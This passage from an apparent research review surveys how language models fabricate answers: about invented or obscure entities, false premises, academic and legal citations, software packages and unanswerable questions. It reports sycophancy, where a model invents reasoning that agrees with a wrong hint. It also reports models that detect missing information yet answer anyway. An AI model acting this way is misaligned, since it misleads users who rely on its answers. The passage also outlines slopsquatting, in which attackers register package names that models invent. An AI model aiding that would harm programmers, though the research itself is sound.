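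Models tended to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in training text, whereas an obscure item leaves just enough to encourage guessing. Bang and colleagues had also found that models could often identify invented entities.

Jung and Gonen reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on real concepts that occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 pairs of abstention rates, covering eight models, four question types and two groups of concepts, the correlation between invented and rare concepts was 0.777. The correlation between invented and common concepts was 0.306. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by admitting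 uncertainty or asking for context.

Rates can be highly correlated without being equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented things, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on the rare things. Both findings could therefore be true of the same models.

The studies also differ in ways that could produce a real disagreement:

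- **Items.** PHANTOMBENCH concepts consist of pieces of real terms and names, so they may seem more familiar to a model than Fan and colleagues' fictitious artworks. Many of its questions also concern meanings, which a model can sometimes work out, while nobody can work out a painting's creator or a paper's DOI.
- **Models.** Jung and Gonen's comparison used seven small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fan and colleagues tested more recent leading models, including GPT-5.2.
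- **Scoring.** Jung and Gonen counted abstentions, so a correct answer about a rare concept counted the same as a fabricated one. Fan and colleagues counted hallucinations as well.

A study's results may depend heavily on which models it tests. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise named people and projects. Some models refused often, while others always wrote a confident biography. A study with many models of the second kind would find little difference between invented and obscure subjects, because those models never refuse.

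It is still unclear whether a leading model is more likely to fabricate an answer about an obscure real thing than about an equally plausible invented one. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same models about matched pairs of real and invented things, and check the answers about the real ones for accuracy.

### How a model recognises a name

Fan and colleagues' explanation fits what researchers have found about the internal signals that show whether a model recognises a name.

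In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small models from that year. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact they asked about wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

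To test whether these features influence answers, the researchers changed the model's activity while it processed a question:

new activity = old activity + α × feature direction

Researchers tested a model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the model's unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and amplifying its known-entity feature reduced them slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer once the researchers amplified the known-entity feature. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which makes it harder for those parts to retrieve facts about it.

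The amplification was about twice as strong as the model's normal overall activity, so this test shows only that the feature can cause refusals. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, which is more convincing evidence because it suggests that the model normally relies on that direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the study included no larger models.

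Recognising a name likewise suppresses the default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers also traced an error of this kind that they had not induced. When they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

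Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features even though the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. This is direct evidence that recognising a name can lead a model to answer when it should abstain, but it comes from a single example. Some other tests failed, including one in which activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

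A famous name does not always increase the risk, either. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists, and all eight model configurations made fewer errors when at least one of the scientists was among the most famous 1%. However, the study tested whether models confuse real people, not whether they abstain from answering.

A model can also contain the recognition signal without using it when it answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. One measure was how concentrated a model's activity is just before it answers. This is the sum of p² over all neurons, where p is a neuron's share of the total squared activity, and it is high when a few neurons account for most of that total.

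Given one famous name and one invented name, the better of two such measures would rank them correctly 95–100% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet the models almost never declined to answer. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented ones, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged caution, but the models could still have said in one sentence that they didn't know.

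Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, at 70–82%, and some of that separation may come from how the invented names look. Obscure real names and invented ones therefore produce fairly similar internal signals in these small models, which is closer to Jung and Gonen's finding than to Fan and colleagues'.

### The detail that a question asks for

The same model may decline to name an invented company's chief executive but say what country an invented building is in. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, using 3,000 questions about invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 kinds of detail. One model answered "United States" when asked what country "Tedoso Hall" is in. Another said it had no information when asked who Emily Brown's father was.

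Lu and colleagues propose that models fabricate more readily when one simple rule links subjects to answers inside the network. They represented each subject and answer as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, then fitted the rule

predicted answer = W × subject + b

to real examples, such as landmarks and their countries. W and b are the same for every example of a given detail. The rule worked well for countries and constellations and less well for chief executives and fathers. If a model has such a rule, it can turn any subject into a plausible answer, including one it has never encountered.

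Across the 15 kinds of detail, a better fit was associated with a higher hallucination rate, defined here as the share of replies that gave a specific answer. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four main models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 0.58 in Mistral Large, which had 123 billion parameters and refused only 32% of the questions.

This doesn't prove that the rule causes the fabrications. There are far fewer countries than chief executives, so a country may be easier to guess. Lu and colleagues found that the number and spread of possible answers did not fully account for the pattern, but they could not completely separate the two explanations.

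These results seem to conflict with Jung and Gonen's suggestion that open-ended questions lead to more fabrication, because a question that asks for a country has far fewer possible answers than one that asks what a term means. The two findings could both hold if models fabricate most when a plausible answer is easy to produce, either because there are few possibilities or because almost any wording will do. Neither study tested this directly.

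### False premises about real things

A question can also assume something false about a real subject. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" is an example, since he won only one. Einstein's name is familiar, so a signal that detects unfamiliar names offers little protection, and the model has to check the claim about him.

Tests of false-premise questions often include questions about invented things. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 false-premise questions, some of them about things that don't exist, to a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model fabricated answers to 69% of them, compared with about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral, which are comparable small models. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

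Some false premises become apparent only after several steps. To see what is wrong with "Which sea does the capital of Austria lie on?", a model must recall that the capital is Vienna and then that Vienna is inland. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) built a dataset of such questions and found that leading models of the time had trouble detecting the false premises across different countries, subjects and types of reasoning.

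Researchers don't always agree on which premises are false. The public dataset FalseQA pairs false-premise questions with answerable ones. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 1,374 of its questions, half of each kind, and reports that "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" appeared in both halves. The study used a reworded version of one copy and did not treat the dataset as a clean benchmark.

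Models trained or prompted to challenge more premises can end up rejecting true ones if they are bad at judging them. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general. A test of false premises therefore also needs ordinary questions, to show whether a model is rejecting true premises.

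In medicine, a false premise may be one detail among many true ones. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted invented details in clinical cases and found that language models were highly vulnerable to them. A case might, for example, include the result of a blood test that doesn't exist. It would be dangerous for a model to interpret the result, and perhaps recommend treatment, instead of questioning the test.

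Random output does not seem to explain the problem. Fan and colleagues note that setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations in Omar and colleagues' study. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each piece of text, and at zero the model picks the most probable one. If the model is most likely to treat the invented detail as real, reducing randomness only makes it do so more consistently.

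### Lacking the fact or going along with the user

A model that gives a date for Einstein's second Nobel Prize may lack the fact that he won only one. It may also have that fact and go along with the user anyway, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A neutral question such as "How many Nobel Prizes did Einstein win?" helps distinguish the two cases. If the model answers "two", it probably lacks the fact or can't recall it. If it answers "one", it had the fact but did not use it to correct the user.

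PHANTOMBENCH allows a rough version of this test. Gemini 3.6 Flash defined 41.6% of the invented terms but treated only 6.3% as real when asked directly whether they existed. Even if it defined every term in that 6.3%, it also defined at least 35% of all the invented terms without accepting them as real when asked. The model could have expressed doubt about those terms but did not when the user took them for granted.

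That may not be sycophancy, because asking whether something exists may lead the model to consider its existence in a way that asking for a definition does not. To show that the model was deferring to the user, a test would have to change only how confidently the user states the premise, but the four PHANTOMBENCH question types also change the task.

Asking a model whether it knows a subject can also give a misleading picture of its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew particular players, films, cities and songs, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. A neutral request for a fact, such as the number of prizes Einstein won, is therefore a better check.

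A model can also both lack the answer and go along with the user. Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint, and the model made up plausible reasoning that agreed with the hint. Removing the hint would not give the model the answer. But a model that knows Einstein won one Nobel Prize may say so if the question is worded neutrally.

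## Requests for citations, quotations and software names

A reference to a journal article always lists the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages. A citation to a court case gives two parties, a court and a year, and a software package has a short name made of familiar technical words. These forms appear so often in training data that models rarely get them wrong. The details are mostly arbitrary, like birthdays, and must be exactly right. A reader may never find a paper under the wrong title, and a computer can't install a package if its name is one letter off.

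The format of a citation also discourages vague answers. A model that is uncertain of a battle's date can give just the century, but a citation calls for a single year, and "sometime in the 2010s" would look like a mistake.

### One invented reference, field by field

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One of the papers the model suggested does not exist.

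| Field | What the model wrote | What a model could infer from the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | Names that appear in marketing research, but not who wrote a particular paper |
| Year | 2010 | A period when people were writing about the subject |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | Most of the vocabulary, but not the exact wording |
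| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A short list of journals that cover the subject |
| Volume and issue | 12(1) | The volume, if the model has the year and knows when the journal began |
| Pages | 1–10 | A plausible length |

Niimi traced several parts of the fabricated reference to real publications. Chitturi and Raghunathan have written a paper together, another paper's title starts with "RFM and CLV", and the journal exists. A reader who checks only one of these parts could easily conclude that the reference is real.

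Niimi then asked for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were right in every detail, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. References to highly cited papers were more accurate. Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors' names became steadily more accurate as citations rose, while co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

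Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces a reference almost word for word once the cited paper has about 1,250 citations. Some of the study's examples contradict this. For one paper with more than 12,000 citations, the model gave the wrong last author, year, journal and pages.

The accuracy of the year did not depend on citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when a topic was active, but the prompt may explain the result instead, because Niimi asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four wrong references that Niimi prints beside the correct versions are also dated 2023.

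In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine smaller open models to list papers on 50 computer science topics from memory, and collected about 108,000 references. When a model listed fifteen at once, it got the title right in 11–40% of references, depending on the model, and the authors in only 3–13%. Authors were the least accurate field for every model, partly because a list of authors usually contains several names to get right. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of five names right would get the whole list right only 59% of the time.

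The citation style, such as APA or Chicago, made almost no difference to accuracy, as one would expect if models know how to format a reference but not the details that belong in it. Models were more accurate when they listed five papers than when they listed fifteen, and the first two references in a list were the most reliable.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier that could spot wrong titles performed close to chance at spotting wrong authors, and other pairs of fields gave similar results. This fits the many references that combine a correct title with invented co-authors.

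Niimi's results may help explain why references are an exception to Kalai and colleagues' singleton argument. It seems that a reference must appear in training text far more than a few times before a model can store it completely, although a citation count only roughly indicates how often a paper appears there.

### How often models invent academic references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. They then looked up every title in four indexes of academic literature.

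Of the 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the indexes did not contain. Another 31% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, 12% named a real paper without a working identifier, and fewer than 2% declined. The five models released in 2026 did better but still invented 35% of their references.

Many references to real papers had errors too. In those with a working identifier, the journal and year were right more than 95% of the time, but the list of authors was right only 52% of the time. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had made up the others. Models that found real papers equally often differed greatly on this point:

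| Model | Real paper with working identifier (share of all responses) | Authors right (share of those papers) | Every field right (share of all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% | 20% |

No model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the last measure. One model gave the exact title of a paper on heart disease and fat tissue, but with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

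Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in only 10% of its responses, the lowest share of any model, but it declined 52% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. The newer model's low rate therefore reflects how often it declined rather than more reliable answers.

The test may overstate the problem. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so some of those passages may have no real paper behind them. The models' invented titles bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, which suggests that the models composed new titles instead of repeating those.

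Models invent references even when a request lets them choose the papers, which should be easier because they can pick famous ones. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for papers in 40 fields of computer science and checked only whether the titles existed. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 51%. The titles that recurred most often over repeated requests were those of very well-known papers.

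The research field mattered almost as much as the model. On average, the 13 models invented 29% of their references in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. A few single-field results reflect oddities of the test. For example, Grok 4 Fast got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong, mostly because it combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues found that models invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. The models' training text could have contained only a few papers from 2025, but the share of invented references also rose steadily over the earlier years.

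Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar pattern with ten models. Every model hallucinated a larger share of its references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" papers than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones (74% versus 55% on average). Hallucination rates also differed between disciplines, from 27% in AI and language processing to 50% in structural engineering, whose papers appear mostly in subscription journals.

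Those rates are too high, because Naser counted a reference as hallucinated unless its details closely matched a database record. Naser estimates that 58% of these references were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. With a looser threshold, the rates for individual models fell from 11–57% to 9–24%. The differences between kinds of request are more believable than the rates themselves, as long as near misses are about equally common in each kind.

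Model rankings do not carry over well between studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested, far ahead of GPT-5. In Naser's test, however, GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, fabricated less often than DeepSeek-V3.1.

Studies of early chatbots found similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. In a 2024 study of references for medical reviews, the rates were 29% for GPT-4 and 91% for Google's Bard. The requests differed too much for these figures to show a trend. GPT-4's 18% came from short literature reviews, in which the model could choose what to cite.

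All these studies measure reference failures, in which the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content-grounding failure, the reference is correct but the source does not support the claim attached to it. Detecting this usually requires reading the source, and often knowing the field.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) classified the errors that scientists notice. Three specialists, with 15 to 40 years of research experience, questioned a system that could consult their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team identified 20 patterns of error in seven categories. The patterns include invented citations and technical terms, citations attached to the wrong claim, events in the wrong order and failed attempts to combine several papers.

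Ten other scientists then used the typology on answers about their own papers. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help, but the typology seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had missed. If authors can overlook such errors in answers about their own work, other readers will probably overlook more. The group was small, and the study was not designed to measure how often each error occurs.

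### Court cases and statutes

A legal citation also has a fixed form and arbitrary contents. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that hallucination rates ranged from 58% of answers for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Both models are long out of date, but invented cases were still appearing in law firms' court filings in April 2026.

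Few later tests ask models to produce case citations from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a benchmark that does, notes that earlier legal datasets typically give a system a fixed collection of cases to choose from. Some of the best evidence comes from essays that models wrote for the Japanese bar exam, in which an annotator marked every mention of a statute or precedent. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 67% of the precedent mentions were hallucinated, compared with 15% of the statute mentions.

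Statutes probably appear more often in training text than most precedents do. Their numbering also makes a nonexistent citation less likely. If an act has 200 sections, even a blind guess between 1 and 200 will name a real one, whereas most combinations of two surnames, a court and a year don't refer to any case.

When a model guesses which section of a law applies, the section it cites can exist and still be the wrong one. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions based on Thai court decisions to 33 models and graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the standards of the Thai bar exam. Answering from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited. They still scored 1.3 and 0.9 points higher, respectively, when given the sections the court had relied on. Choosing the wrong section accounts for only part of those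 gains, because they also include the benefit of reading the exact text.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.4 from memory and 8.0 when given the court's sections. Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, recalled almost no Thai law. So recall of statutes varies widely between current models, at least for a country whose law is a small part of most training text.

### Quotations and web addresses

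A model that has learned what a book argues can paraphrase it, but a quotation has to match word for word. Famous lines appear so often in training text that models can usually recite them. A model asked for an ordinary sentence from an ordinary book may know the author's opinions and style well enough to write something the author could have said.

Researchers have measured invented quotations much less often than invented references. In the Japanese study, a mention counted as hallucinated if its quotation of a statute or precedent contradicted the original, but the published rates do not separate these misquotations from other errors.

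*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) examines programming requests that nobody could fulfil. One request falsely assumed that Intel processors guarantee that a certain memory operation is atomic. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120B supported this assumption with an invented quotation from Intel's manual: the operation "is guaranteed to be atomic on all current Intel-64 processors".

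Models can easily remember the name of a major site, but the rest of a web address, the path to a particular page, is often arbitrary. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked the pages that AI agents tried to open while researching financial questions. For Claude Fable 5, 27% of these attempts went to sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches, such as well-known sources of financial data. Addresses that agents recalled failed considerably more often than addresses they had found by searching. Some of the failures came from sites that block automated visitors, so the failure rate does not measure how often agents invented addresses.

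A link does not make a reference more trustworthy. In Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, 18% of the invented references included a link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

### Packages that the user names

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A user may ask a model how to use a package that does not exist, which is a question with a false premise, or the model may suggest a nonexistent package for a task the user described.

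Dasu and colleagues studied the first situation. They wrote 270 requests that had no solution and 91 similar ones that did. Some of the unsolvable requests named a nonexistent package or feature, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. They gave all the requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

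The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and declined 31%. For the rest, they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelt name. They wrongly declined only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had no general tendency to decline.

The hallucination rate, here the share of replies to requests for something nonexistent, varied widely between programming ecosystems:

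| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crates | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

The npm rate may be high partly because the registry holds about four million names, so an unfamiliar one does not stand out. Each row is based on 20 requests or fewer, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

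The replies often looked like real documentation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an install command, usage examples, configuration options and a security tip for "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on the same request. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest overall hallucination rate, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which might persuade a user not to check.

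The fabrication rate for theoretically impossible algorithms fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, but for nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out from general principles that an algorithm is impossible, but it needs information about the registry's contents to rule out a package called "dotenv-vault-lite".

Models hallucinated less when a request contained a visible flaw. The rate was only 14% for requests with a misspelt package name, presumably because the real name was familiar and easy to identify. The rate also seemed to depend on wording. It was 64% for requests that presented the task as routine, such as writing an example for internal documentation, compared with about 43% for casual questions and questions from learners. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part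 of this gap.

Dasu and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if it warned that a package might not exist but then wrote code for it anyway. Such replies made up 19% of the hallucinations. PHANTOMBENCH would have counted them as abstentions, because it accepted any expression of doubt. Dasu and colleagues' study included none of the leading closed models. Gemini 3.6 Flash readily defined invented terms, which suggests that closed models share the weakness, but doesn't show how severe it would be for packages.

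### Packages that the model suggests

When a model chooses the package itself, it usually picks a real one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming prompts, then checked the package names in their responses against PyPI and npm. The share of package mentions that referred to packages that did not exist at the time ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini).

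These figures aren't directly comparable with the 94% for npm packages. That rate covers only requests in which the package did not exist, so a model could avoid fabricating only by noticing that it didn't. Churilov's rates cover all the packages that models mentioned, and most programming tasks can be solved with a popular package.

Spracklen and colleagues had earlier tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the same prompts and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, scored 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up. However, the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training text, which would make their rates look lower than they are.

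Even a low rate of invented package names is dangerous when models repeat the same ones. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which nonexistent names recur, and register a malicious package under one of them. Registration is free and open to anyone with an email address. When a model later suggests that name and a programmer installs the package, the programmer downloads the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

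Churilov found 2,282 invented package names, 104 of which came from all five models. An attacker who registered one of those 104 could reach users of several companies' products, although registry rules protect some of the names. Just over half of the 104 were one character away from a real package's name.

Invented references seem to repeat much less often than invented package names. Naser found that a title given by at least three models matched a real publication 96% of the time, compared with 17% for a title given by only one. Package names are short and follow a few conventions, so different models can easily make the same wrong guess, whereas a ten-word title can vary in far more ways. Most package names on which models agree are surely real too, but an attacker can exploit the ones that aren't.

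Attackers have been slow to use these invented names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names, roughly 1%, had been registered. One of these packages contained malware, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time. Its names were registered no more often than the rest, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

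A package name found in the registry can still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and its detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions as suspicious. Half of the flagged mentions named packages that did not exist. The other half named real packages, but many of these had names similar to those of better-known projects. For example, Python programs import the image-processing package scikit-image as "skimage", but a programmer who installs "skimage" gets a different package.

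## Questions with no available answer and familiar questions with a changed detail

A model cannot answer some questions, however much it has learned. Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. The chatbot can ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose, but it can't name a single dose without making up a weight.

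### Unanswerable and underspecified questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use the dog's prescription to introduce a test of 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

| Kind | Why the model can't simply answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Is there life elsewhere in the universe? |
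| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | A maths problem without its numbers |
| Underspecified intent | The user could mean several things | What is the legal drinking age? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
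| Subjective | The answer depends on opinion | Which Beatles album is the best? |

Their main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstained. They counted clarifying questions, caveats and partial answers as abstentions.

The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Qwen2.5 32B abstained most often, on an average of 71% of the questions, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the questions at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. The kind of question mattered much more. Some models abstained on nearly all the questions in a set about unknowable things, but on almost none in a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Most models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

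A model can fail to abstain without fabricating an answer. Naming a favourite Beatles album is expressing an opinion, and giving the American drinking age is guessing which country the user meant. But to give the dog's dose, the model has to invent a fact.

Vague questions are common. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier on several popular test sets and flagged between 16% and more than half of the questions as underspecified, depending on the set. Their title is an example, since it doesn't say which sport, country or year. But vague questions don't necessarily lead models to invent answers. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that leaving details out of requests to AI research agents made their answers less complete without increasing hallucination. An agent can pick one reading of a vague request and still find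 real facts about it.

### Reasoning and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less often on unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, although both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions.

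The reasoning models often invented the missing part of a problem. Their intermediate text sometimes included doubts that were absent from the final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on maths and science questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers teaches models to be too definite, but their own results support this only modestly. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, published a version from each stage of training, so the effect of the reward stage can be measured separately. That stage lowered abstention from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion one. The two models with large drops had learned to reason mainly by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, abstained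 on 66% of the questions, about as often as the better ordinary models.

Accuracy on factual questions also seems to depend on how a model is trained. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that accuracy rose in all four models trained with both example reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but tended to fall in models trained with only one of the two. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, cautions that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training data and rewards also changed.

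Later tests of abstention have had mixed results:

- **Small and medium open models.** Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Relative to their performance on answerable questions, the reasoning versions abstained less well, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing.
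- **The same model with reasoning on and off.** Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 13 models about features that the video game *Minecraft* gained after their training. Without supplied documents, turning reasoning on significantly lowered abstention in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly raised it in none.
- **Robot instructions.** *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures with instructions that a robot could not or should not simply carry out, such as one that mentions an object missing from the scene. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.
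- **Nonexistent bugs.** *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that weren't there. Its rate of correct abstention went from 61.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 65.8% at the highest, a change well within the margin of error. Rewording the prompt made a larger difference.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning when asked about obscure and invented things. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower abstention, but it has lowered it more often. Allowing the model to abstain seems more dependable. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention in both kinds of model with a prompt that described when not to answer, and the models still rarely abstained on answerable questions.

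Models often detect that a question can't be answered and answer it anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their intermediate text, then kept writing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal activity of reasoning models reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten steps of additional training corrected the answers while this internal detection stayed the same.

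Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained four small reasoning models to stop once they had established whether a question contained enough information. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter. Before this training, the models often reasoned for longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The 83 people in the comparison study took about the same time on both and abstained more reliably than all the reasoning models. But the people had an easier task, because they saw examples first and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to report missing information without being prompted.

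### Events after the training data ends

A model's pretraining text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If a fact has changed since then, the model may give the outdated version. For a question about something entirely new, it has no old answer to repeat, so any specific reply is a guess.

Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* questions are about new content. One is how many armour points a horse gets from copper horse armour, which the game's online wiki first documented in July 2025. The correct answer is 4, but Llama 3.3 70B fabricated an answer of 8. Qwen3 32B, which had received passages about older kinds of armour, answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points.

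The second reply would have been largely right if the armour had been made up. A model has no direct way to tell a new thing from a made-up one, because neither appears in its training text. The safest reply is that the model knows of no such item, but that someone may have added it since the model was trained.

Thakur and colleagues counted a reply as a correct abstention only if the model admitted that it lacked the information, not if it flatly denied that the item existed. The 27 models, some tested both with and without reasoning, abstained on an average of only 17% of the 300 questions when they had no documents. Models abstained less with reasoning, but most of the abstentions that disappeared became denials, so this finding would change if denials counted as abstentions. The prompt also did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and such a reminder might have reduced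 the denials.

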